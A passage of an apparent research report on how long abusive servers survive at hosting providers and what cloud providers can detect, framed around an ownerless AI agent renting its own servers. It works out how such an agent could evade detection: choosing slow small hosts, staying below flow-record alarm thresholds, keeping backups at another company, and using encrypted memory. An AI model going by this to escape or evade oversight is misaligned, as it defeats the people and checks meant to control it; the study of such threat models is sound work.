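Malware servers are a closer match to an agent, because criminals often rent them. *Driving in the Cloud* (Nappa, Rafique and Caballero, 2013) tracked 488 exploit servers, which attack visitors' browsers to install malware. At least 60 per cent belonged to cloud hosting services, mostly companies that rent out virtual servers. The median lifetime was 16 hours, but 10 per cent lasted more than a week and some lasted two and a half months.

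These lifetimes depend on whether the researchers tracked domain names, servers or groups of servers. An earlier study tracked exploit sites by domain name and found a median lifetime of 2.5 hours. Nappa and colleagues tracked servers by IP address, since many domain names can lead to one machine. They also grouped servers that the same criminals seemed to run. Groups with several servers had a median lifetime of 5.5 days, because the criminals replaced the servers they lost.

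Nappa and colleagues also complained about 19 long-lived servers. Each complaint included strong evidence, a recording of the server attacking a test machine. Even so, 61 per cent of the complaints received no reply, and the servers stayed up for an average of 4.3 days after the complaints. The study had no control group, so some servers may have gone offline for reasons other than the complaints. The researchers also picked servers that had already outlasted most others, so the hosts of these servers may have been unusually slow to act.

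The malware tracker abuse.ch timed many more complaints in 2018. Across 38,924 of them, the mean time from complaint to removal was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes. Of more than 600 hosts, 16 per cent averaged under six hours and 2 per cent under one hour. Some of these averages mean little because the two fastest hosts had each removed only one site.

In January 2019 abuse.ch reported a much slower mean of 8 days, 10 hours and 24 minutes. The earlier figure was probably too low, though hosts may also have slowed down. In 2018 abuse.ch noted that its reaction times left out some sites that had been online for more than three months. As hosts removed such sites, the mean would have risen even if no host had become slower. The Italian host CriticalCase, for example, had an average reaction time of 21 hours and 58 minutes and 151 malware addresses online on both dates. These were probably the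 same addresses, in which case the host looked fast because its average left out the malware it hadn't removed.

Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in their *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* for the European Commission, measured how long harmful addresses stayed online after appearing on a blacklist. Their survival curves for the most abused registrars and networks show the share still online at each age instead of a single average. They also estimated that 41 per cent of the domain names spreading malware in spring 2021 belonged to legitimate owners of hacked sites. These owners usually want the malware removed. When a customer controls all the software on a server, Bayer and colleagues consider the operator best placed to stop abuse. An ownerless agent would be its own operator, leaving only the host to stop any abuse.

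Harmful files that look innocent can stay online much longer. Stivala and colleagues checked 4.6 million links to lure PDFs, some of which were kept in object storage, a cloud service for storing large numbers of files. Criminals need these PDFs to stay online long enough to rank high in search results. In the control group of the researchers' notification trial, files disappeared at a rate of 6 per cent a month. At that rate, half would still be online after 11 months.

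The table gives the year of publication. A median of zero means that at least half of the sites were already offline when the researchers first visited.

| What stayed online | Source | Clock starts | Median | Mean | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | Moore and Clayton, 2007 | Report to PhishTank | 20 hours | 62 hours | 1,695 |
| Phishing on free web space, known to the brand | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | First known sighting | 0 | 4 hours | 240 |
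| Phishing on free web space, missed by the brand | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | First known sighting | 29 hours | 115 hours | 155 |
| Fake escrow agents | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | First known sighting | 25 hours | 9 days | 696 |
| Money-laundering recruitment | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | First known sighting | 8 days | 13 days | 67 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | Report to the hotline | 12 days | 30 days | 2,585 |
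| Online pharmacies | Moore and Clayton, 2008 | First known sighting | 59 days | 57 days | 82 |
| Exploit servers | Nappa and colleagues, 2013 | First sighting | 16 hours | – | Up to 488 |
| Exploit servers after a complaint | Nappa and colleagues, 2013 | Complaint | – | 4.3 days | 19 |
| Malware sites | abuse.ch, 2018 | Complaint | – | 3.1 days | 38,924 |
| Malware sites | abuse.ch, 2019 | Probably the complaint | – | 8.4 days | – |
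| Phishing addresses | Lee and colleagues, 2025 | Detection | 5.5 hours | 54 hours | 286,237 |

### Servers that nobody reports

Researchers can measure how long a site or server takes to be removed only if someone has found it. This creates a selection problem, because listed sites may differ from unlisted ones, and being listed may itself get a site removed sooner.

Moore and Clayton could measure part of this effect because they had lists of phishing sites from the brand owner and from others. Of 395 sites on free web space, the brand owner knew about 240, which lasted 4 hours on average. The 155 it missed lasted 115 hours. The gap was similar on hacked machines, at 3.5 hours against 104. The brand owner's list alone would have made phishing sites seem much shorter-lived than they were.

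Follow-up work by the same researchers had similar results. Sites that a takedown company never learned of lasted about five days longer, and when the company learned of a site late, the delay averaged two days (CircleID, 2008). The complaints themselves probably explain much of the gap, although the missed sites may have differed in other ways, for instance because criminals advertised them less. A site that stays up longer has more time to come to the company's attention, which should have made the known sites last longer than the missed ones, but they lasted less time.

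The sites that the brand owner missed were still on someone else's list. Moore and Clayton looked for fake escrow sites that the volunteers had missed by searching the web for 81 unusual phrases that these sites tended to copy from one another. An average search found about ten sites, of which the volunteers knew only two or three.

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many sites are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one list has $n_1$ sites, the other has $n_2$, and $m$ sites are on both, the estimated total is

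$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Moore and Clayton applied this method to one set of websites that recruited money launderers. Spam emails to one of the researchers advertised 44 of these sites, public lists contained 18, and 14 were in both. The estimated total is 44 × 18 / 14, or about 57 sites. The two sources together contained 48, so about nine were probably missing from both.

The calculation assumes that every site has a similar chance of appearing on each list, and that appearing on one list doesn't change a site's chance of appearing on the other. A server that sends no spam, attacks nobody and tricks nobody has practically no chance of appearing on any abuse list, so comparing more lists would not reveal how many such servers exist or how long they stay online.

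Larger lists still miss many phishing addresses. Of the addresses that Lee and colleagues tracked, 18 per cent were on Google's Safe Browsing list, which several major browsers use to warn their users, and none were on PhishTank, the source of the 2007 sample. Small differences in how the lists record an address may explain some of the mismatch.

To time the removal of servers that draw no complaints, researchers have to set up the servers themselves. The break-ins that Canali and colleagues staged in 2013 come closest to such a test. Across 22 hosts and a combined 542 days of hosting, there was one detection before the researchers complained. If hosts notice such misuse at a constant rate, half of them would notice it within ln 2 × 542 days, or about a year. One detection is too few for a precise estimate, and the data are also compatible with a median of just over two months. Hosts would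 probably take longer to notice a quiet agent on a virtual server than these deliberately obvious break-ins, unless monitoring has improved a great deal since then.

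## Do some hosts handle abuse better than others?

Hosts differ widely in how quickly they remove abuse, which averages such as the three days in abuse.ch's 2018 malware figures don't show. An agent that can choose where to rent could pick a host that is slower than average. Spamhaus publishes host-by-host figures twice a year for command-and-control servers, which criminals often rent as an agent would.

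Between January and June 2026, Spamhaus found 14,952 of these servers. DigitalOcean had the most, with 1,017, down 29 per cent from the previous half-year. Alibaba had 588 (down 61 per cent), Contabo 374 (up 8 per cent) and Amazon 335 (down 38 per cent).

### New servers and active servers

Spamhaus takes a high number of newly found servers as a sign that a host checks its customers poorly, or doesn't make its resellers check theirs. That number doesn't measure how quickly the abuse desk responds to reports, so Spamhaus also ranks hosts by how many active servers they have. In its view, every host in this second ranking either has an abuse problem or doesn't act properly on reports. DigitalOcean also came first in this ranking, with 77 active servers, followed by Alibaba with 71. Amazon had 41 and Contabo 14.

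Some hosts do much better on one measure, new servers or active servers, than on the other. Contabo had slightly more new servers than in the previous half-year, but its active servers fell from 85 to 14. Amazon's new servers fell by more than a third, but its active servers only fell from 42 to 41. For every 100 new servers, Contabo had about 4 active ones, DigitalOcean 8, and Alibaba and Amazon 12 each. The Slovenian network vpsdedicated.net had 42 active servers. It had too few new servers to enter the top 20 for new servers, where the lowest figure was 155, so it had at least 27 active servers for every 100 new ones.

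These ratios are only a rough guide to how slowly a host removes servers. Stark Industries, the "bulletproof" host that shelters criminals, had 931 new servers but isn't among the 20 networks with the most active ones, so it had at most 14 active servers, or fewer than 2 per 100 new ones. That ratio is among the lowest, probably because the criminals soon abandoned many of the servers or other networks cut them off, rather than because the host removed them quickly.

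### Count, rate and lifetime

A large host has more customers than a small one, so it will usually have more criminals among them. For example, a host that rents out a million servers will usually have more criminal customers than one that rents out 100,000.

| Over 180 days | Host A | Host B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control servers found | 500 | 100 | A |
| Found per 10,000 servers rented out | 5 | 10 | B |
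| Average time until removal | 20 days | 2 days | A |
| Active at any moment | 56 | 1 | A |

The last row is the number of new servers per day times their average lifetime (for host A, 500/180 × 20). Relative to its size, host B lets in twice as many criminals, but it removes them ten times as fast. An agent that expected complaints would last longer at host A, while one that expected none would only need to get an account, which might be easier at host B.

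Real rates vary far more than this. According to the Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity* (2026), 93,145 of DigitalOcean's 3.1 million addresses were listed for malware in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3 in 100. For one of Google's networks, the figure was 21,113 out of 54.5 million, or about 4 in 10,000. Some little-known networks had much higher rates. Akari Networks had 24,038 listed addresses out of 28,416, or 85 per cent, up from 75 addresses in the previous quarter. Such a sudden jump may mean that somebody began listing whole blocks of addresses instead of individual machines.

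The rate also depends on how one measures size. The Dutch police wanted to know which hosts in their country were the worst. In *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016) tried to answer this with eight sources of abuse data from 2014. They measured each host's size by the number of addresses its network announced, the number of addresses that hosted websites, and the number of domain names. They ranked the hosts by every combination of data source and size measure, then merged the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each host points for its place in each ranking.

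Only seven of the 20 hosts that scored worst overall were among the worst 20 on every measure of size. A host that packs thousands of websites onto a few addresses can have a high abuse rate per address and a low one per domain. Many hosts could therefore drop out of the worst 20 if the researchers chose a different measure of size.

Noroozian and colleagues also scored hosts on how long abuse stayed online. This correlated only weakly with how much abuse a host had (0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match), and some hosts with a great deal of abuse removed it quickly. The researchers could calculate durations from only two of their sources, so poor data may have weakened the correlation. One host scored worst for the amount of abuse and close to worst for its duration, which suggests negligence, though it may simply have rented out machines that customers had to look after themselves.

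### How much is the host's own doing?

Hosts that appear in such rankings often object that they are merely large. To find out how far this is true, Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, counted the phishing domains reported in 2015 at 45,358 hosts. They then tried to predict each host's count from the nature of its business:

$$\ln \lambda_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \beta_3 x_{i3} + \beta_4 x_{i4}$$

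Here $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of phishing domains at host $i$. The $x$ values are the base-10 logarithms of the number of addresses assigned to the host, the number of those addresses with websites, and the number of domains, plus the percentage of domains on shared addresses as a fourth factor. The $\beta$ values are the weights of these factors, estimated from the data.

These four factors explained 84 per cent of the variation in phishing counts, while the number of assigned addresses alone explained only 22 per cent. In that simpler model, a host with ten times as many addresses had about 3.3 times as much phishing ($e^{1.186}$). Dividing by the number of addresses assumes that the larger host would have ten times as much, so it makes large hosts look better than they should. Host A in the example is ten times the size of host B and has five times as many command-and-control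 servers, which is good if the expected ratio is ten but bad if it is 3.3. Command-and-control servers may not follow the same pattern as phishing.

A host's effort may still matter a good deal, despite the 84 per cent figure. At least half of the hosts had no reported phishing, while one had 11,455 phishing domains. Much of the variation is therefore between a few very large hosts and the rest, and size was bound to explain most of that. One host could still have several times as many phishing domains as another of the same size.

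To study such differences, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues picked 105 hosts at random and paired each with the most similar host they could find. For these hosts, they collected details that would have taken too much work to gather for all 45,358, such as prices and the share of websites that use WordPress, a popular program for building websites. Hosts had more phishing if more of their sites were popular or used WordPress, and less if they charged more. A host whose cheapest plan cost $50 a year more than another's would have about 30 per cent less phishing, other things being equal.

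Together, the additional factors explained 77 per cent of the remaining variation in this sample. But missing data reduced the final model to 82 observations, and its published fit statistics imply that it had about 70 parameters. A model with that many parameters for so few observations can fit its data closely by chance. A different list of phishing sites gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but it covered the same hosts and part of the same year.

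Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues had no direct measure of what hosts did for security. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* came closer to one by checking 442,684 websites at 1,259 shared hosts for 15 signs of good or bad security, such as up-to-date software and protected login cookies. Factor analysis grouped signs that tended to occur together into four aspects of security. A site's host explained 27 per cent of the variation in the security of server software and 20 per cent for web applications, but less than 8 per cent for the two aspects that depend mainly on the site's owner.

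Host size explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse. The four aspects of security explained 19 per cent of the remaining variation for phishing and 10 per cent for malware. Among hosts of the same size, the tenth with the best web-application security would have less than a quarter as many phishing incidents as the tenth with the worst. Careful hosts may also attract careful customers, so better software probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

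A host that keeps its customers' software up to date prevents criminals from breaking into their sites. An agent that pays for its own account doesn't need to break in, so a host could keep all that software up to date and still rent to an ownerless agent. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to long-lived command-and-control servers, where a few bad hosts may account for most of the problem.

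### Unwanted traffic from clouds

*Quantifying Cloud Misbehavior*, a University of Southern California study by Tandon, Mirkovic and Charnsethikul, examined the kind of hosting that an agent needs. It defines a cloud as any organisation that rents out servers on which customers can install their own software. The researchers identified about 6,000 clouds, which together held 5.4 per cent of public IPv4 addresses. In three sets of traffic records from early 2020, clouds sent between 45 and 55 per cent of all scans. Two of the sets came from large blocks of unused addresses, which ordinary users have no reason to contact. Clouds also accounted for between 22 and 96 per cent of the entries in ten sets of blocklist data.

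These shares may be somewhat too high. Tandon and colleagues checked by hand whether the worst networks in each dataset were clouds, so they were more likely to miss a cloud with little abuse than one with a lot. They also didn't separate security researchers' internet scans from criminals' scans.

Tandon and colleagues found that 25 clouds sent 90 per cent of the scans that came from clouds, and they conclude that securing those 25 would greatly reduce attacks on the internet. DigitalOcean and OVH were among the most misused across the 13 datasets. Abuse was still highly concentrated in May 2026, when the 50 networks with the most malicious links had 94 per cent of the total, according to the *topDNS Report* (2026) from eco, a German internet industry association.

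After Tandon and colleagues adjusted for size, 90 per cent of the organisations ranked as the worst offenders had fewer than ten blocks of 256 addresses. A campaign against the largest sources of unwanted traffic would leave most of these small hosts alone. Attackers could move to them, and an agent needs only one host to keep running.

Attackers also spread their infrastructure across several companies. *Double-Edged Sword* (Tarahomi, 2026) summarises University of Twente research on where .com domains host their websites, email and domain-name servers. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of blocklisted domains that kept all three in the cloud dropped sharply. More used the cloud mainly for the website, which Tarahomi thinks may help attackers evade detection or depend less on one provider.

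An agent could do something similar by running its program at one company and keeping its backups at another. The first company could then stop the program but not delete the agent. The research covers domains rather than agents, so it shows only that attackers find such arrangements practical.

Tarahomi also reports that clouds with a large market share don't necessarily have a large share of malicious domains, and infers that their policies and abuse handling matter. They probably do, but the clouds may also differ in prices and customers, which *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* linked to the amount of phishing.

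### Did the large hosts improve in 2025 and 2026?

Spamhaus published the same counts for both halves of 2025, which makes it possible to compare early 2026 with a year before.

| Host | New, Jan–Jun 2025 | New, Jul–Dec 2025 | New, Jan–Jun 2026 | Active, Jan–Jun 2025 | Active, Jul–Dec 2025 | Active, Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean | 539 | 1,428 | 1,017 | 135 | 175 | 77 |
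| Alibaba | 1,291 | 1,502 | 588 | 277 | 150 | 71 |
| Tencent | 774 | 879 | 302 | 213 | 97 | 35 |
| ColoCrossing | 323 | 729 | 589 | 76 | 87 | 14 or fewer |
| Amazon | 502 | 543 | 335 | 74 | 42 | 41 |
| Contabo | 215 | 346 | 374 | 43 | 85 | 14 |
| Microsoft | 222 | 261 | 172 | 36 | 27 | 25 |

All seven hosts had fewer active servers in early 2026 than a year earlier. At DigitalOcean, ColoCrossing and Contabo, the number rose in late 2025 and then fell sharply. Across all the networks in the ranking, active servers fell from about 1,000 in late 2025 to 566. New servers fell less steeply, by 30 per cent, so the large hosts probably got faster at removing this kind of server.

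The hosts made less progress at keeping criminals out. DigitalOcean, ColoCrossing and Contabo each had between 74 and 89 per cent more new criminal servers in early 2026 than in early 2025. The numbers fell at Alibaba, Tencent, Amazon and Microsoft, but not necessarily because of anything those hosts did. Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals also use, accounted for more than a third of the worldwide decline in the first half of 2026. Spamhaus doesn't know whether somebody disrupted the criminals who used it or they switched to other tools.

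Malware figures are less encouraging. The Cybercrime Information Center found that the number of malware addresses rose by 57 per cent at DigitalOcean and by 164 per cent at OVH between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Worldwide, eco counted 24 per cent more malware links in May 2026 than in June 2025, after a much higher peak in December. Both counts depend on how hard people looked, so they don't prove that hosts became more careless. But they are no evidence that the progress with command-and-control servers extended to other kinds of abuse.

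### One slow host is enough

Substantial improvements at the large hosts may do little to stop an agent that can move to another host. If 95 out of 100 hosts removed an agent within a day and the other five took 60 days, the median would be one day and the mean about four. An agent that chose a new host at random after each removal would still spend about three-quarters of its time at the five slow ones (300 of every 395 days). If the 95 faster hosts halved their removal time, the mean would fall only from about 4 days to 3.5. An agent that recorded how long it lasted at each host could favor the slow ones instead of choosing at random.

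But the slowest hosts have drawbacks for an agent. Stark Industries, for instance, is on Spamhaus's DROP lists, so an agent hosted there could lose access to its model. A small host that is slow to act but not notorious would suit it better. The figures for vpsdedicated.net suggest that such hosts exist, though they don't show whether that host ignores complaints or just had a bad half-year.

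## What can a cloud provider see without looking inside a server?

Even a provider that handles abuse quickly has to know which server to remove. To find ownerless agents without waiting for complaints, it would have to start from the information it already has. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines this information to work out how cloud companies could help governments oversee AI, drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with large and small companies. Providers keep customer details, billing records and measurements of how their machines run, but they don't normally keep or inspect customers' code and data.

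A cloud provider can measure much more if an agent runs its own copy of a model on rented graphics processors than if the agent buys access to a model elsewhere.

### Accounts, payments and orders

A provider's account records typically include the customer's name, email address, phone number and payment details, and sometimes identity documents. The provider also records when someone signed in, from which IP address, and on what kind of device. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information, which is why identity checks matter.

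The sign-in records may be more useful than the name. If nobody has signed in from a phone or laptop for a year, but the server keeps running and the payments keep arriving, the provider has some reason to wonder who is in charge. But many companies manage their servers entirely through software, and the owner of an agent such as OpenClaw can send it instructions through a messaging service without signing in to the hosting account.

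Payments have similar limits. A card payment leads to a bank that has its own records of the cardholder, but a crypto payment leads to a wallet, which may belong to the agent.

Customers of a large cloud order servers by sending commands to the provider's control system, so the provider knows what each customer ordered, when, and how long it ran. The provider needs this information for billing, and Heim and colleagues think customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify. *Resource Central*, by Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, uses this kind of information to describe how long virtual servers on Microsoft Azure lasted, how large customers' deployments were and how much capacity they used.

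A provider could use such records to spot mass rentals, like the Delft researchers' thousand servers, or a server that orders more servers, as a growing agent might. But ordinary businesses also use software that adds servers when a website gets busy. A single server that runs for months and orders nothing stands out even less.

### Processor load

To share a physical machine among customers, a provider has to measure how much processor time and memory each virtual server uses, but it can do this without knowing what the customers' programs do. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a system that limits the power use of individual virtual servers in Azure's data centres. Its developers couldn't measure how the limits affected customers' programs, because the servers were "black boxes" to them. *Coach* (2025), about fitting more virtual servers onto each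 machine, calls virtual servers "opaque to the platform".

An agent that buys access to a model spends much of its time waiting for the model to answer, so its server would be nearly idle. A provider can detect a cryptocurrency miner by its heavy load, but it couldn't detect this agent that way. Load alone wouldn't have exposed Stratsec's attacks either.

### What graphics processors reveal

Graphics processors do different work when they train a model than when they run a finished one. In training, they compute an answer, work out how each of the model's weights should change, and then update the weights. Running a finished model, which is called inference, requires only the first step. Working out the changes takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer, so training needs roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

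The simplest way to tell the two apart is to look at the size of the order. Heim and colleagues estimate how much computation a customer could have done from

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of processors, $P$ the peak number of operations each can perform per second, $u$ the share of that peak they actually reach, and $t$ the rental time in seconds. In 2023 an American executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report any training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. Heim and colleagues calculated that such a run would occupy about 60,000 Nvidia H100 processors for 90 days.

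An agent might need two servers to run its own trillion-parameter model, with 16 H100s between them. That training run used 3,750 times as many. Heim and colleagues want to monitor only the largest customers, partly to protect everyone else's privacy, so their scheme would not cover this agent.

Providers can also classify smaller jobs from hardware measurements. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of AI model. They doubt that the classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if the provider reports customers to a regulator.

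Accuracy has since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. At that rate, a provider would wrongly flag about 300 of every 10,000 customers using graphics processors for other work.

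Providers can rely on these readings only if the customer can't alter them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host machine's operating system, but someone who rents a whole physical server might. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the view that current graphics processors offer few readings an outsider can trust. They test whether the time a processor takes to complete set tasks could be used instead.

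Power readings are harder to falsify if the provider takes them outside the server. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 processor. In tests with 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. They tested only one processor, and a provider would have to fit a probe to every processor it wanted to check.

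Coarser power measurements also differ between training and inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which inference left about 21 per cent of the power capacity spare, but training left only about 3 per cent because many processors peaked at the same moment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an inspector might recognise training from the power use of an entire data centre, on the assumption that one job dominates the building. This method would therefore not help find an agent on two servers.

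Most of this research is about training, because regulators want to know who is building powerful models, but an agent that runs its own model is doing inference. With a perfect classifier, the host could detect a language model running on the rented machines, but it would detect the same thing for any company that runs its own chatbot there. If the agent buys access to a model elsewhere, its host has no AI computation to classify.

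### Three months of traffic at a major cloud

Flow records are like an itemised phone bill, which lists the calls but not what anyone said. In *The Dark Menace*, Miao, Potharaju and colleagues (2015) used them to look for attacks to and from a major unnamed cloud with more than ten data centres and over 10,000 customer services. They had more than 200 terabytes of records from May, November and December 2013.

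The cloud's routers recorded only one packet in 4,096 (a packet is a small unit of data sent over a network). Miao and colleagues added up the recorded packets for each service's public address, minute by minute, and applied four kinds of test:

- Volume tests looked for a sudden rise in traffic of a particular type, which could mean that a server was flooding a victim.
- Spread tests looked for a sudden rise in the number of outside machines that an address contacted. The threshold was 10 machines for password guessing and 20 for spam, counting only machines that appeared in the sample.
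- Signature tests looked for packets with combinations of control flags that normal software doesn't send but port scanners do. One such packet was enough.
- Contact tests looked for traffic to or from machines already known to distribute malicious web content.

To check the results, Miao and colleagues compared them with 129 reports in which the cloud's security staff had confirmed an outgoing attack. The tests had detected 108 of these attacks, or 83.7 per cent. Of the 21 they missed, 14 involved phishing or malware hosting, which look like ordinary web traffic in flow records. The other seven were password-guessing attacks on services that the tests didn't cover.

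The 83.7 per cent figure covers only attacks that someone noticed and reported, because the cloud provider wrote an incident report only after an outsider had complained. It therefore doesn't show what share of all attacks the tests could find. The tests could also correct mistakes by staff, who had concluded in four cases that there was no attack when the researchers showed that there had been one.

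Staff at this cloud usually examined a customer's account records because of a complaint. They first checked the logs of their security equipment, then the customer's profile and payment information, where they might notice that the customer had no identifiable owner.

The cloud provider quickly closed many abusive accounts. On one day in May, hundreds of its addresses sent spam to thousands of mail servers, accounting for 40 per cent of that month's outgoing spam incidents. A typical address sent spam for an hour, stopped for five hours and then started again. Most of the addresses belonged to free trial accounts, which the provider soon shut down. About 98 per cent of the addresses had no earlier record of spam. The rest had been sending it slowly, some for up to a month.

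Flow records can also show that somebody has taken over a server. One customer's server had been silent for a long time when 85 outside machines began guessing its password. On the eighth day it started flooding other sites with traffic, and it continued for more than two days, eventually hitting 491 sites. An escaped agent that broke into someone else's server might leave a similar trail, but an agent that rented its own server wouldn't need to leave one.

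### How an agent would look in the same records

The volume test compared the number of sampled packets in the current minute, $x_t$, with a weighted average of the previous ten minutes, $m_t$. It raised an alarm if

$$x_t - m_t > 100$$

Each sampled packet represents about 4,096 real ones, so a rise of 100 sampled packets a minute means about 6,800 more real packets a second (100 × 4,096 / 60). Miao and colleagues round this to 7,000.

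Suppose an agent exchanges an average of 10 packets a second with a model service. That is 600 packets a minute, and the routers would record an average of about 0.15 packets a minute. The agent's traffic would have to rise almost 700-fold to trigger the alarm.

| Traffic | Real packets per second | Sampled packets per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calling a model (assumed) | 10 | 0.15 |
| Typical spamming address in 2013 | 2,266 | 33 |
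| Rise needed for a volume alarm | about 6,800 | 100 |
| Hijacked server at the peak of its flood | 23,000 | 337 |

The typical spammer was also below the volume threshold, but it could trigger the spread test by contacting many mail servers. An agent that calls one model service and writes to a few customers wouldn't trigger that test, and its ordinary software wouldn't send packets with abnormal control flags.

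These tests could miss even an agent that attacked somebody. The agent in the invented complaint about password guessing attacked a single mail server. The spread test looked for attacks on many machines and covered only three remote-login systems, not email, so only the victim's complaint would have alerted the provider.

A quiet agent is hard to find mainly because its traffic resembles that of ordinary customers, not because routers record only a sample of packets. At 10 packets a second, the routers would record about 210 of the agent's packets a day, and the chance that they would record none in a given hour is about 1 in 6,600. The provider could therefore list every server that regularly contacted a known model service. However, the list would include the servers of any small business whose software uses AI, and the flow records would not show which server was running the agent.

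Miao and colleagues studied one cloud in 2013, and providers may now keep more detailed records or use more sensitive tests. Either change would help most against agents that behave like attackers. A cloud firewall did flag the activity of an agent called ROME.

Flow records are also a poor way to find out whether a person still manages a server. If the owner logs in remotely and the session takes 500 packets, the routers have only about an 11 per cent chance of recording any of them. A month without a recorded login would therefore prove very little. Complete records would be more useful, but the provider would have to distinguish the owner's logins from strangers' attempts to guess passwords. An owner can also control an agent without logging in to its server.

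### Name look-ups and outside reports

Before a server connects to a website or model service, it usually looks up the service's address by name. The cloud in Miao and colleagues' study ran its own name servers for its customers. A provider that logs these look-ups can see which service a customer wants to reach, even if several services share an address. But customers can use another company's name servers, and the name of a model service doesn't reveal who controls the agent.

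Outsiders can detect some misuse from the traffic that reaches them. Tandon and colleagues looked for scans coming from clouds in sampled flow records from a regional network in the United States. For each block of 256 addresses, they counted the attempts to open a connection, subtracted the traffic that seemed to belong to established connections, and treated any positive result as an estimate of the number of scans. Many of a scanner's attempts fail, but an agent's calls to a model normally produce established connections, so this method would count those calls as a sign of normal use.

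A provider can learn from outside reports that a server has harmed or deceived someone, which its own measurements cannot show. If an agent has done neither, outsiders can tell the provider little.

### Reading the disk or memory

A provider could learn more by scanning a server's disk or memory, but it would then be reading the customer's programs and data instead of measuring their effects. A virus scan of this kind apparently found Canali and colleagues' web shell on shared web space.

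Providers are more restrained with rented servers. Staff at the cloud Miao and colleagues studied might examine a customer's virtual disk if the customer asked. According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't access customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep their systems working or comply with the law. Internal rules typically require a record of which employee looked at the data, when, and who authorised it.

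Many providers also offer security services that customers can use on their own servers, often free or as part of the standard package. If an ownerless agent opened its own account, it would be the customer, so the provider would need the agent's permission to inspect it with these services.

An inspection could confirm that the server runs an AI agent, because staff could read the agent's program, instructions and stored messages. It might also lead to a person. For example, Conway's setup program prompts for the address of the automaton's creator, and the provider might find that address on the disk. But the creator may have given up control since then, and a lack of recent messages from an owner wouldn't prove that the agent has no owner.

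### Encrypted memory

Confidential computing can prevent the provider from reading a program while it runs. The program runs in a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, and the customer decides which code and data to reveal and to whom. Many recent Intel and AMD server processors have such an area, as does Nvidia's H100, and providers increasingly offer the feature.

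If an agent used encrypted memory properly, its host couldn't read its instructions or copy its wallet key from memory, even with a court order. The host would still have the account details, bills, running time and flow records, and could still switch the machine off.

The same technology could help customers prove things about their servers, because the processor can certify one fact, such as which program is running, without exposing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes checks on AI work that would keep the customer's code and data confidential in a similar way. In 2024 Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully tested such methods in commercial use. An agent might use them to prove that it runs a particular program, but this would not show whether a person is responsible for it.

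### The case for not looking further

Most customers have done nothing to justify a search. On an average day in Miao and colleagues' data, 0.11 per cent of the cloud's service addresses sent out an attack. Searching every server for the attackers would have meant examining about 900 addresses that sent no attack for each one that did. Ownerless agents are probably much rarer than those attackers, so a search for them would examine far more uninvolved addresses for each agent it found.

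Customers also keep trade secrets and other people's personal data on their servers. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable for providers to check on customers by directly accessing their code and data. They point out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restrict how providers handle personal data.

Even measurements taken from outside a server can expose private information if they are detailed enough. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that public clouds restrict access to hardware readings because attackers could use power measurements to infer sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a language model were active. A provider that collected more detailed measurements to find agents would also learn more about all its other customers. Heim and colleagues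 want providers to state in their terms what they measure, how they store it and what they use it for.

These limits have exceptions. Some laws require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and courts can order them to hand over data. Heim and colleagues also suggest spot checks, in which a provider asks a customer to explain suspicious activity, as a bank does with an unusual payment. The provider could do this without looking inside the server or bothering most customers, but it would have no particular reason to ask about an agent whose activity didn't look suspicious.

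## Would a well-behaved agent with no owner break the host's rules?

A host that discovered an agent with no owner on one of its servers would probably find little in its rules against what the agent does, as long as the agent pays on time, attacks nobody and answers its mail. The host would have a stronger case about how the agent got the account, since software can't sign a contract for itself. Large hosts can also drop customers who have broken no rule, though AWS has to give a month's notice.

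### What customers may not do

Hosts list forbidden uses in an acceptable-use policy, which is part of the contract. AWS (2021) forbids illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, promoting violence, child sexual abuse, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. None of these six bans depends on who or what runs the account. AWS last updated the policy in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Its service terms from May 2026 also ban mining cryptocurrency (AWS (2026)), which rules out one way for an agent to earn money.

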